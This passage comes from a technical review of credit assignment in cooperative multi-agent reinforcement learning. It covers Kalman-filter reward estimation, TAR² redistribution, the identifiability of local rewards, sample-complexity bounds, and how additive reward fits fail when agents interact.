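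Suppose the agent's estimates of the state's reward $r(i)$ and the drift $b$ are both 0, with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, and the team reward is 10. The filter assigns four fifths of the prediction error to $r(i)$ and one fifth to $b$, so the new estimates are 8 and 2. Their sum is now known exactly, but each estimate still has a variance of 0.8. On a first visit to a state, Chang and colleagues initialise its reward at $g_t-\hat b_{t-1}$, the team reward minus the previous estimate of the drift. The agent then learns from its estimate of its own reward instead of the team reward.

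The filter doesn't need past steps, so its memory use is constant. Updating $P$, which has $(m+1)^2$ entries, or 676 for a grid of 25 cells, takes the most computation. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the computation to inverting a matrix with one row per state, but the team reward is a single number, so $CP'C^\top$ is too, and the formula only requires dividing by it.

They first tested the method on one agent with artificial noise that followed the model exactly. The agent's own rewards were at most 20, but the signal it received ranged from about −10 to 250. The filter recovered the rewards apart from a constant offset of about −4, which did not change the best policy. It also worked when the noise swung suddenly, which the model did not allow for.

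In the main test, ten agents moved around a five-by-five grid at the same time. An agent received a reward of 20 in one cell and 10 in another, and after either reward it jumped to a different cell. It lost 1 for bumping into a wall. The agents could not interfere with each other, and the team reward was the sum of their individual rewards. Most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy. Three settled on slightly worse ones, which Chang and colleagues attribute mainly to how much those agents explored.

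Ten ordinary learners that used the team reward directly did well at first, and about half of them found the best policy. When the others went from contributing almost nothing to contributing a lot, the successful agents got worse because they could not distinguish this change from the effects of their own actions. The filter puts such a change into $b$.

This test favours the method because the team reward really is additive. The drift assumption is less accurate, since $b$ jumps when a teammate earns 20 at one step and nothing at the next, but the estimates were still good enough. Chang and colleagues also tried a harder problem, in which eight mobile relay nodes on a small grid had to keep a communication network connected. A relay's value depends on where the others are, yet the filtering agents still outperformed ordinary learners on average over ten runs. However, ordinary learners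 that use the raw team reward are a weak baseline.

If all the agents are improving steadily, $b$ will rise instead of wandering. Chang and colleagues suggest adding a hidden trend $u$ to model this, so that $b_{t+1}=b_t+u_t+z_t$. They also point out that small errors in the estimated rewards have a limited effect. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the values computed from them are off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With their discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 in the rewards can become an error of 10 in the values.

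### Redistributing the return of a whole episode

Some newer methods also give each agent a reward of its own at each step, but do not require it to depend on that agent alone. In TAR², which Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, designed for teams that receive a single reward $R$ at the end of an episode, agent $i$'s share at step $t$ is

$$r_{i,t}=w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\;w^{\text{time}}_t\;R$$

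The time weights sum to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights sum to 1 over the team at each step. Suppose two agents earn $R=10$ in an episode of two steps with time weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at the first step and 0.8 and 0.2 at the second, the agents receive 1.5 each at the first step and 5.6 and 1.4 at the second, for a total of 10.

A network computes the weights from the whole team's trajectory, using attention first across time steps and then across agents. Attention lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that the second stage identifies which teammates are relevant to each agent. The 2025 version also takes the final outcome as an input, so it can only assign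 weights once the episode is over. Training reduces the squared difference between the return and the sum of the network's raw predictions. The network also learns to predict the agents' actions, which is meant to improve its internal representation of the game. After training, the program rescales the predictions into positive fractions that sum to 1.

Under this constraint, the shares always add up, whether or not the reward is additive. In the landmark game, when both agents are on the landmark, shares of ½ and ½ are valid, and so are 0.9 and 0.1. A large error from an additive fit on varied records suggests that the agents interact, but the total in TAR² can't be used to detect this.

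Requiring positive fractions also rules out some correct splits. If one agent contributed 12 and the other lowered the team's return by 2, the return is 10. TAR² cannot assign the second agent a negative share, so it would reward that agent even though it hurt the team.

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found that TAR² led to higher returns than an even split and two earlier redistribution methods in three football scenarios and three simulated battles. Learning became unstable when they removed the rescaling. Their theoretical claim that the redistributed rewards leave the best policies unchanged is less convincing. It relies on a theorem about adding differences of a potential, a function of the current state, to the reward, but the potential in their proof also depends on how the episode ends, so the theorem does not apply directly. In a revised version, *Redistributing Rewards Across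 Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues warn that guarantees based on making the shares sum to the team reward depend on the learned model's accuracy.

### Which method suits which team

The Kalman filter is the natural choice if an agent has no access to its teammates' states and actions, even during training. Its calculation does not get longer as the team grows, but $b$ has to account for more agents and usually fluctuates more. The filter also needs a manageable number of distinct states, so continuous positions would first have to be divided into grid cells.

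More often, a central program can record every agent during training, and the agents act without it only afterwards. Both ridge regression and LOMAQ's networks work here because each fitted local reward needs only one agent's input. Ridge regression is preferable when the options are few and discrete, because it has a single solution for a given $\lambda$ and takes almost no time. Even 100 agents with ten actions each need only 1,000 columns. Networks are better for continuous inputs, and sharing weights makes them practical for large teams of similar agents, but the result depends on the training settings and is harder to check.

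TAR² suits tasks where the reward arrives only at the end of an episode and the whole team's trajectory is available. Its attention across agents compares every pair, so that part of the computation grows with the square of the team size. It is a poor choice for measuring one agent's individual contribution, because changing a teammate's behaviour can change that agent's share.

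## What team-reward data can and cannot determine

Suppose the team reward really is a sum of local rewards, so interactions between agents don't prevent an exact fit. The regression can still get the local rewards wrong while predicting every recorded team reward correctly, because different splits can have the same sum. Some of these errors are harmless, but others change what the agents learn to do. Even when only one split fits, finding it from team rewards can take far more trials than learning from local rewards directly.

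### Constants that can move between agents

Take $K$ agents and two splits, $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$, with the same total for every joint action. Let $d_k(a_k)=\varphi'_k(a_k)-\varphi_k(a_k)$ be the difference between agent $k$'s terms. Then

$$d_1(a_1)+d_2(a_2)+\dots+d_K(a_K)=0$$

for every joint action. If only agent 1 changes its action, the other terms stay the same, so $d_1$ has to stay the same too. It is therefore a constant, and so are all the others. The $K$ constants must sum to zero, which leaves $K-1$ of them free. A team of four agents with five actions each has 20 unknowns, and even unlimited data leaves three free constants. Deshmukh and colleagues reach the same count, $K-1$, from their matrix $\Psi^\top\Psi$.

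The penalty in ridge regression fixes the constants so that every agent's numbers always have the same total, which means that equal totals are not evidence about the agents. In the earlier example, agent 1's −0.25 and 2.75 sum to 2.5, and so do agent 2's 0.25 and 2.25.

Sharing one reward network among all the agents removes this freedom, since adding $c$ to the network's output would add $Kc$ to the total. The freedom returns if the network also receives each agent's type. In a team that always has five drones and five lorries, adding 1 to every drone's reward and subtracting 1 from every lorry's leaves the total unchanged. A few episodes with six drones and four lorries would rule out this shift, since it would add 2 to their total.

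The problem is worse if the agents' local inputs overlap. Suppose a team's two agents can both see whether a door is open. Adding 10 to agent 1's reward and subtracting 10 from agent 2's whenever the door is open would leave the sum correct, but agent 1 would learn to open the door and agent 2 to close it. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) describes a similar freedom in additive Q-functions and treats it as harmless, because each agent only compares the values of its own actions in the current state. With rewards it can do harm, because an agent's actions affect which states come next.

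### When an offset changes behaviour

The Kalman filter of Chang and colleagues has the same freedom, since subtracting 4 from the agent's reward in every state and adding 4 to the drifting term $b$ leaves the prediction unchanged. This could explain the offset of about −4 in their grid world, where the filter estimated about −4 for most cells, whose true reward was 0, and about 16 for the cell worth 20. Chang and colleagues attribute the offset to the initial guesses, saying that if most are too low, all the estimates end up too low by the same amount.

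The offset was harmless in the grid world because the task there never ends. In a continuing task, adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state under every policy. With $c=-4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, all values fall by 40, so the best policy stays the same.

Offsets can still slow learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Centering* that standard methods perform much worse when a constant shifts the rewards. Their example is a loop of three states that pays 3 once per lap. At $\gamma=0.99$ the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so the learner has to detect differences of one or two between numbers near 100. They subtract a running average of the rewards from each reward, which reduces the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Each agent could do the same with its local reward, which would remove any constant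 offset.

If an agent can end the episode early, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

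An offset of 4 has similar effects in a small delivery task. Suppose agent 1 can deliver a parcel worth 20, which ends the episode, or end the episode at once and get nothing. The delivery takes at least seven steps, the time limit is 20 steps, and there is no discounting. The table gives agent 1's total reward if the split moves 4 per step from agent 1 to agent 2, or the other way:

| Agent 1's choice | True reward | Offset of −4 per step | Offset of +4 per step |
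|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at once (1 step) | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Deliver after 7 steps | 20 | −8 | 48 |
| Deliver after 20 steps | 20 | −60 | 100 |

Agent 1 does best by giving up under the negative offset and by waiting until the last moment under the positive one. Both splits predict the team reward perfectly, so more data of the same kind cannot reveal the mistake.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports related failures in agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. Rewards that are always positive encourage agents to prolong the episode, and rewards that are always negative encourage them to end it, because steps after the end implicitly count as zero. One remedy is to keep counting rewards until the time limit and fit a separate reward for the finished state. In the delivery task, every choice would then carry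 the offset for all 20 steps, and the ranking would be correct again. Another remedy is to decide in advance that an idle agent earns zero, which fixes the constants if the team earns nothing when everyone is idle. Subtracting the average reward does not help, because in an episode of variable length the subtraction is itself an offset.

### Agents that always act alike

The argument that only constants are free assumes that the records cover every joint action. In practice, they cover only the joint actions the agents took. Suppose agent 1's switch from action 0 to action 1 raises the team reward by 8, agent 2's switch lowers it by 3, and the two agents have always chosen the same action. The records then contain only two joint actions, with team rewards $r(0,0)=0$ and $r(1,1)=5$. From these we can infer only that the two switches together add 5. Contributions of 8 and −3 fit the records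 perfectly, and so do 0 and 5.

Ridge regression with a small penalty gives each agent 2.5, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. Agent 2 would then receive a positive reward for an action that lowers the team reward by 3. If the rewards have no noise, one record of agent 1 acting alone, with a team reward of 8, would correct both estimates.

*Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends the even division of credit, arguing that two centre-backs who always play together make intuitively identical contributions and should get identical ratings. This may be fair for rating players whom nobody plans to separate, but it is risky as a training signal because the two agents will change their behaviour separately.

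With noise, near-perfect agreement is almost as bad as perfect agreement. Suppose each of two agents chooses action 1 half the time, they agree in a fraction $q$ of $N$ records, and the noise in the team reward has variance $\sigma^2$. Without a penalty, the estimated effect of either agent's switch has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,q(1-q)}$$

Agents that choose independently agree in half the records, and the estimated effect of each switch then has variance $4\sigma^2/N$. If they agree in 99 per cent of the records, this variance is about 25 times as large, so the same precision takes about 25 times as many records. The estimated joint effect of both switches has variance $4\sigma^2/(Nq)$, where $q$ is the fraction of records in which the agents agree, so its variance decreases as they agree more often.

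Ice hockey provides real cases. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) estimates players' contributions by regressing goals on who was on the ice. Pavel Datsyuk spent 90 per cent of his power-play time, when the other team is short of a player, with his teammate Nicklas Lidstrom. Without the ridge penalty, the regression estimated Lidstrom's contribution at about 4 goals per 60 minutes and Datsyuk's as negative, although Datsyuk was one of the best forwards in the league. Ridge regression changed the estimates to 1.37 and 0.77. These are more believable, but mainly because hockey fans already know something about both players, and nobody has that knowledge about a newly trained agent.

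Macdonald's earlier paper, *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players* (2010), reports standard errors for its player ratings. Daniel Sedin spent 92 per cent of his playing time with his twin brother Henrik, and their ratings had standard errors of about 0.33 goals per 60 minutes, the largest of any regular players. The smallest errors among skaters were about 0.18, and the ten skaters with the smallest errors had all played for at least two teams.

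For learning agents, exploration is the equivalent of changing teams, and each agent has to explore independently. Suppose two agents that would otherwise always act alike each pick one of their two actions at random in 10 per cent of steps. They then disagree in 9.5 per cent of the records, and the estimates need about three times as many records as they would with fully random play. If both agents explore at the same moments and make the same random choice, the records are no more informative than they would be without exploration.

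Agents that always do opposite things cause a similar problem. When a dispatcher gives every order to exactly one of two drivers, the records show how much more one driver earns than the other, but not what either driver adds compared with both staying parked, because that never happened.

### Checking whether the records fix a local reward

Prediction error on new records doesn't reveal these problems if the agents behave as before, because all the competing splits predict the same team reward in the situations that occur. Their predictions differ only when the agents start to act differently, as training makes them do.

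Chemists have the same difficulty, because their models often predict a material's energy as a sum over its atoms, but only the total has a physical definition. *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models* (Chong, Grasselli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure called local prediction rigidity, which is how steeply the fitting loss rises if one forces a single local prediction away from its fitted value and refits everything else. A steep rise means that the data constrain the prediction tightly.

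For ridge regression on a table of actions, the rigidity of a quantity $v^\top\varphi$ is

$$\frac{1}{v^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi+\lambda I)^{-1}v}$$

where the vector $v$ selects the quantity of interest. Chong and colleagues apply it to individual local predictions. For a team, the effect of a switch is more useful, because individual local rewards contain the free constants. To get it, set $v$ to 1 for the new action, −1 for the old one and 0 elsewhere.

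With two agents, four records and $\lambda=0.01$, the rigidity of agent 1's switch depends on which joint actions the records cover. It is about 1 if they cover all four joint actions, and about 0.01 if two records are of $(0,0)$ and two are of $(1,1)$. Forcing the estimate of the switch to be wrong by 1 would raise the loss by about 1 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second.

The remaining 0.01 comes entirely from the penalty. If halving $\lambda$ also halves the rigidity, the records contribute nothing to that estimate. The formula does not use the team rewards, so one can run this check on a planned set of joint actions before playing any of them.

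Chong and colleagues tested the measure on gallium arsenide. When every training example contained equal numbers of the two elements, the division of energy between them was close to arbitrary. Replacing 10 per cent of the examples with ones that had a different ratio resolved this. In a larger test on carbon, they replaced 10 of 1,000 training structures with ones in which all atoms have identical surroundings. In those structures, each atom's share is the total divided by the number of atoms. This change reduced the uncertainty of local predictions by up to 87 per cent, while the error on totals hardly changed (from 12 per cent to at most 14). The equivalent for a team would be a few episodes in which identical agents all do the same thing in equivalent situations.

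Neural networks have no such exact formula, but one can train several from different random starts and compare the local rewards they assign. Chong and colleagues found that ten networks disagreed most where their approximate rigidity was lowest. Disagreement is a clear warning that the data may not determine the local rewards, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because training may bias all the networks toward the same arbitrary split, just as ridge regression always divides evenly.

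### How many trials a team reward requires

Even with good exploration, a team reward provides little information per trial. Bagnell and Ng used this to prove a lower bound in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their game has one state and one step. Each of $n$ agents has two actions. The right one gives a local reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, and the team reward is the average of the local rewards. For each agent, a separate fair coin flip determines which action is right. The team reward is additive, and the learner may know this.

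The proof counts the policies that a learner could end up with:

1. The team reward can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ sequences of rewards.
2. A learner without randomness chooses its final policy from that sequence alone, so it has at most $(n+1)^m$ possible final policies.
3. Any fixed policy gets about half the agents right on average. The probability that it gets at least 90 per cent right is at most $e^{-0.32n}$, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent random values strays from its expected value.
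4. The probability that any of the possible final policies is that good is therefore at most $(n+1)^m e^{-0.32n}$.

Unless this last number is at least 1/4, some version of the game defeats the learner. Solving for $m$ gives the minimum number of trials, with natural logarithms:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{0.32\,n+\log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

The theorem covers any target within 0.05 of the best possible team reward, and a short argument extends it to learners that use randomness. For $n=100$ the bound is 6.6, so the learner needs at least 7 trials. For $n=100{,}000$ the bound is about 2,779.4, so it needs at least 2,780. Bagnell and Ng imagine 100,000 traffic lights with one trial per day and say learning would take on the order of 100,000 days. That figure leaves out the logarithm. The bound, which includes it, is 2,780 days, or more than seven years.

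The bound grows at the right rate. Finding every agent's right action is essentially the puzzle of finding counterfeit coins by weighing groups of them on a spring scale. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) credits Erdős and Rényi with proving in 1963 that the minimum number of weighings for $n$ coins grows as $n/\log n$. According to *Graph Connectivity and Single Element Recovery via Linear and OR Queries* (2020), the minimum is about $2n/\log n$ if all the weighings must be planned in advance. With logarithms to base 2, that is roughly 12,000 weighings for 100,000 coins. These schemes rely on knowing that each coin has one of two weights. Least squares does not use this fact and needs $n+1$ suitably varied records, or 100,001 in this example.

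If each agent sees its own local reward, a single trial solves the noiseless game, because an agent that gets 0 knows that its other action is right. With noise, all the agents still learn from the same trials, and adding agents only raises the chance that at least one estimate is far off. Suppose local rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we want a 95 per cent probability that every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, 450 samples of each action are enough for 100 agents, and 795 are enough for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials needed grows only as $\log n$ in a broader class of problems with several steps, provided that each agent directly affects only a few known neighbours and that the agents explore every local situation often enough.

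They also ran an experiment in which the right action paid 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong action with probability 0.2. One learner saw the local rewards, and the other saw only the team reward and split it by least squares, with one set of terms per agent. The learner with local rewards did better, as expected from the noise. The text reports 400 agents, but the graph of learning progress is labeled 200. With 400 agents, the noise in the summed reward has a standard deviation of 8, and one agent's choice changes the expected sum by only 0.6. Estimating that effect to within a standard error of 0.3 takes about 3,200 random trials from team rewards and about seven from the agent's own rewards.

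The least-squares split still did significantly better than a method that adjusted the policies directly from the team reward. A split can therefore make better use of the records, but it adds no information to them. The fitted local rewards are calculated from the recorded actions and team rewards, so the lower bound applies to every method that learns from these fitted rewards, including, according to Bagnell and Ng, the approach of Chang and colleagues. Le and Ta similarly call adding up rewards a one-way operation, because the local rewards can't be recovered from the team reward alone.

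Additional knowledge makes it possible to beat the bound. The worst case requires each agent's right action to be unrelated to the others', which is unlikely in a team of similar agents. If all 100,000 traffic lights have the same right action, one trial in which they all choose the same action is enough to find it. This is the best argument for sharing a reward network among similar agents, as LOMAQ does.

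## What the additive fit learns when agents overlap or depend on each other

When the team reward depends on interactions between agents, no sum of local rewards can reproduce it, no matter how many records there are. Least squares still returns an additive fit, which has a simple formula if the agents act independently. The formula shows that each agent's local reward depends on how its teammates behaved in the recorded play, so fitting to records with different teammate behavior can change an agent's reward for the same action.

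### The formula for independent agents

Let $x_i$ stand for agent $i$'s local state and action, and let $f_i(x_i)$ be its fitted local reward. At the least-squares solution, the errors average zero over all records with the same value of $x_i$. Otherwise we could shift $f_i$ at that value and predict better. Therefore

$$E\Big[r-\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_j)\,\Big|\,x_i\Big]=0$$

for every agent and every value of $x_i$. If the agents act independently, knowing $x_i$ gives no information about the others, so their terms contribute only their averages:

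$$f_i(x_i)=E[r\mid x_i]-\sum_{j\ne i}E[f_j]$$

The averages of all $n$ terms sum to $E[r]$, because the fit is correct on average. Adding up the $n$ equations gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[r\mid x_i]-(n-1)\,E[r]$$

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* derives the same formula for additive Q-functions, with the Q-learning target in place of $r$. It argues that an equally simple formula is unlikely to exist without independence.

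The formula gives the fitted value of a switch as the difference between the average team rewards under the agent's two options. An agent that ignored its teammates and kept a running average of the team reward for each of its options would arrive at the same difference. The additive fit's estimate is less noisy because it accounts for the teammates' separate effects, but it handles interactions no better.

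For two agents with two options each, the errors have a simple form too. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the agents choose option 1, and let $D$ be the mixed difference. Then

$$r-\text{fit}=D\,(x_1-p_1)(x_2-p_2)$$

and the mean squared error is $D^2\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$.

### Overpaying for a shared landmark

In the landmark game, an agent on the landmark always sees a team reward of 1. An agent off it sees 1 only when its teammate is there, which has probability $p$. So $E[r\mid x_i]=p+(1-p)x_i$ and $E[r]=2p-p^2$, and the best additive fit is

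$$p^2+(1-p)(x_1+x_2)$$

with a mean squared error of $p^2(1-p)^2$. The true rewards are 0 with nobody on the landmark and 1 otherwise. The fit predicts:

| $p$ | Nobody on the landmark | One agent | Both agents | Each agent's reward for being there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.1 |

At $p=0.1$ the agents share the landmark in only one record in a hundred, so even a large error there adds little to the average loss. The fit is nearly right in the common cases but predicts 1.81 when the agents share the landmark, although the true reward is 1.

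Zohar and colleagues saw this when they trained their reward networks on two agents and one landmark and plotted the learned rewards against each agent's distance from the landmark. The additive model predicted 2 when both agents were on the landmark. We would expect this if the agents rarely met, since the formula gives 1.98 at $p=0.01$. In their 15-agent navigation experiments, each agent could observe how many others shared its landmark, so those results don't test this failure.

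The overestimate can be much larger in bigger teams. If any one of 15 agents can cover the landmark and each is there 1 per cent of the time, the fit predicts a reward of about 13 when all 15 stand on it together, while the true reward is still 1.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* that agents can settle on redundant behaviour when a method ignores overlap. In one of their examples, a team of drones is rewarded for the number of distinct objects it has in view. An additive fit to early flights, in which two drones rarely see the same object, would give a drone almost full credit for watching something its teammates already cover. Chen and colleagues plan for one drone at a time and credit each drone only with the reward it adds to that of the drones already planned. If the drones' movements are known and independent, and an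 extra drone never lowers the reward, this method achieves at least half of the best possible total reward. However, the planner has to know the reward any subset of the team would get on its own, which recorded play usually doesn't include.

### Rewards that move with the policy

As the agents learn to head for the landmark, $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and each agent's reward for being there falls from 0.9 to 0.1, even though the game hasn't changed. Both rewards are correct averages of what an agent adds, given how often its teammate is already there. The drop does no harm in the plain landmark game, because the reward for going to the landmark stays positive.

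It matters when an agent can do something else instead, such as a side job that adds 0.5 to the team reward for each agent that does it. The team then earns 1.5 if the agents split up and 1 if they do the same thing. The side job's reward is additive, so the fit represents it exactly, and an agent's learned gain from choosing the landmark over the side job is $(1-p)-0.5$.

Now let both agents share a reward network, choose the option with the higher learned reward nine times in ten, and refit on the latest records after every round:

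1. Both agents start out preferring the side job, so $p=0.1$ and the learned gain is $+0.4$.
2. Both switch to the landmark, so $p=0.9$ and the gain is $-0.4$.
3. Both switch back, and the cycle repeats.

The agents average 1.09 per step, whereas a pair that split up and explored just as much would average 1.41. Smaller policy changes would reduce the swings, but agents that stay identical would then settle near $p=0.5$ and average 1.25.

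With separate reward terms, splitting up is stable once it happens. If agent 1 is usually on the landmark and agent 2 is usually at the side job, the learned gain from choosing the landmark over the side job is $+0.4$ for agent 1 and $-0.4$ for agent 2, so both stay where they are. Sharing a network makes learning more efficient in a large team, but it removes the differences between agents that would let them divide the work.

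### Tasks that need both agents

If a crate takes two robots to lift, the team reward is $x_1x_2$. A robot that helps sees a reward of 1 only when its teammate helps too, so $E[r\mid x_i]=p\,x_i$ and the best additive fit is

$$-p^2+p\,(x_1+x_2)$$

At $p=0.1$, the fit predicts 0.19 for a successful lift that is worth 1, and each robot's reward for helping is 0.1. At $p=0.9$, the prediction is 0.99 and each robot's reward is 0.9. The fit therefore gives too little reward for cooperation when cooperation is rare, which is when the robots most need an incentive to try it.

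A small energy penalty can be enough to stop the robots from learning to help. Suppose each robot that helps uses energy worth 0.2, so a joint lift is worth 0.6 and a failed attempt by one robot is worth $-0.2$. The learned reward for helping is now $p-0.2$. Robots that help 10 per cent of the time learn that helping is worth $-0.1$, so they help less, and the learned reward falls further. If they had started at 90 per cent, they would have learned a reward of 0.7 and kept helping. Unlike overlap, where a change in behaviour weakens the reward that caused it, complementarity makes the change strengthen that reward, so the outcome depends on where the agents start.

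The parity game, which pays $+1$ if two drivers choose the same side and $-1$ if they don't, combines both problems. If each driver chooses side 1 with probability $p$, the learned reward for choosing side 1 over side 0 is $4p-2$. At $p=0.5$ this is zero, so the fit predicts 0 for every joint choice and its mean squared error is 1, the entire variance of the reward. At $p=0.6$ it is $+0.4$, which reinforces the drivers' slight preference for side 1. This is fine here, since either side works. But the fit only reinforces a convention the drivers had already begun to form, so in a game where one convention is better, it could just as easily strengthen the worse one.

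### The same failure in larger games

In a one-step game the Q-function equals the reward, so experiments on additive Q-functions in such games also test additive reward fits. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* reports an experiment with two agents and three actions each. The team receives 8 if both choose the first action, $-12$ if only one does, and 0 otherwise. When play is uniformly random, the formula for the additive fit predicts $-6.22$ for the joint action worth 8, the lowest prediction in the table. A trained value-decomposition network gave $-6.23$ and a larger version gave $-6.24$, since a bigger network is still limited to a sum.

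With the same payoffs, the fit depends on how often the agents chose each action in the data. If each agent chooses the first action with probability $p$, its average reward is $20p-12$ for that action and $-12p$ for either of the others. The first action therefore looks better only when $p$ is above 3/8, which is slightly more often than under uniform play, where $p=1/3$. As a result, agents that choose uniformly at random will learn to avoid the best joint action, and the fit will support it if they already use it most of the time.

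A theorem in the same paper fits this pattern. When agents collect their own data with little random exploration, additive Q-learning has at least one solution that gives the optimal policy and doesn't change with further updates, but the agents aren't guaranteed to find it. With uniformly random data, the values can grow without limit, as they do in a two-state game with $\gamma$ above 0.8, because errors from one round enter the targets of the next. A reward fit can't diverge in this way, since its targets are the recorded rewards.

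Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, are more optimistic about models in which a network combines the agents' values without such restrictions. They prove that if the agents mostly choose the actions that currently look best, training moves away from solutions that fit every reward but lead to the wrong joint action. The proof assumes that a perfect fit exists. An additive model cannot fit the rewards perfectly when the agents interact, so the result does not apply to it.

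Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways of grouping agents on six-agent games. They trained each model on 100,000 uniformly random joint actions and then checked which joint action it ranked highest. The table shows what the additive model's choice earned in four of the games:

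| Game | Team reward | Best possible | Additive model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Size of the smaller group when the agents split between two actions | 3 | 1.3 on average |
| Platonia | 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 if all choose action 0, 3 if none do, 0 if only some do | 6 | 3 |
| Aloha | 2 for each radio message that gets through, −1 for each that meets interference from a neighbour | 6 | 0 |

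The formula explains these results. In Dispersion, both actions have the same average, so the best fit values them equally and the choice between them is arbitrary. In Platonia, sending a telegram averages 0.19 and staying idle averages 0.94, so all six agents stay idle and earn nothing. In Aloha, six islands lie in a two-by-three grid. If its neighbours act at random, an island that sends a message lowers the expected team reward by about 1.4 if it is in a corner and by 2.5 if it is in the middle, so every island stays silent.

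Castellini and colleagues call the problem in Climb relative overgeneralisation: agents undervalue an action because it usually fails, although it would give the highest reward if everyone chose it. The fit predicts about $-1.2$ for the best joint action, which is worth 6, even though its ranking of all 729 joint actions has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking.

The additive model did much better in a firefighting game, where it identified about 700 of the 779 optimal joint actions. In this game, one agent at a burning house earns 2, and two agents together earn 3 instead of 4. The mixed difference at each house is only $-1$, and each agent can reach two houses, so it overlaps with few others.

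Castellini and colleagues also trained independent learners, each of which predicted the team reward from its own action alone. In firefighting, these learners had a mean squared error of 3.55, compared with 0.16 for the additive model, but the two methods ranked joint actions about equally well in this and the other games. The formula implies this for uniformly random play, where fitting a sum makes the predictions more accurate without changing which action each agent prefers.

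These games were chosen to be difficult, but additive models also fail on random ones. *QTRAN* (2019) tested 310 games with two agents, three actions per agent, and random payoffs between 0 and 1. It compared value-decomposition networks with QMIX, which replaces their sum with a more flexible function that never decreases when one agent's value rises. Both failed to learn the best policy in more than half of the games whose payoffs such a function can't represent. QMIX did better than value-decomposition networks in 14 games and worse in five, so the extra flexibility helped only a little.

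### From a wrong fit to wrong credit

An error in the predicted team reward doesn't always cause an error in an agent's credit. If the fit is too high by the same amount for all of an agent's options, the agent still learns which one is best. Deshmukh and colleagues make this precise for teams whose members act one after another and see what earlier agents did. They define an agent's credit as the expected team reward once its action is known, minus the expected team reward just before it acts. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fitted reward minus the true expected reward. The error in agent $k$'s credit is then at most

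$$E[\delta_k]+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\,d_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the most that $\varepsilon$ can change when only agent $k$ changes its action, and the average is over later agents' actions. The second term covers indirect effects. It multiplies the largest error on any joint action, $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty$, by $d_k$, which measures how strongly agent $k$'s action can change what later agents do. This term is zero if later agents ignore agent $k$, and both terms are zero if the fit is exact.

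In the landmark game at $p=0.1$, suppose agent 2 moves second and sees agent 1 already on the landmark. Joining it adds nothing, so agent 2's true credit is 0, but the additive fit gives it 0.81. The bound on this error is 0.9, because $\varepsilon$ is 0.81 if agent 2 joins and $-0.09$ if it stays away. The bound is fairly tight here and shows how a poor fit distorts credit. But recorded play alone isn't enough to certify a fit with it, because calculating the bound requires the error on every joint action, including those that never occurred.

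Deshmukh and colleagues used a four-agent simulation to test how much this matters compared with ordinary noise. They varied the interactions by raising the weight on random pair terms from 0, where the reward is additive, to 1, where pair terms and one-agent terms vary equally. Each method learned from 16 noisy plays.

COSAC's error grew with the interactions but stayed below that of every other method. With the interactions at full strength, it was about half that of C3, the method that replays parts of the task. With only 16 plays, noise caused more error than the additive assumption did. C3 doesn't assume that the reward is additive, so its error should keep falling with more replays, whereas the part of COSAC's error that comes from the assumption would remain.

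Deshmukh and colleagues compared training with COSAC to training with a method that gives every agent the same team score, and averaged the results over different interaction strengths. The shared score did slightly better with two agents, and COSAC did clearly better with ten. A wrong additive fit can therefore still be useful if the team is large and the interactions are moderate.

### Signs of failure in practice

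The first thing to check is the fit's error on new records, relative to how much the team reward varies. The table shows three measures for the landmark game. The last column applies the rule of Zohar and colleagues for discarding steps, with its tolerance of 0.2 for two agents:

| $p$ | Mean squared error | Share of the reward's variance left unexplained | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 5% | 1% |
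| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 82% | 1% |

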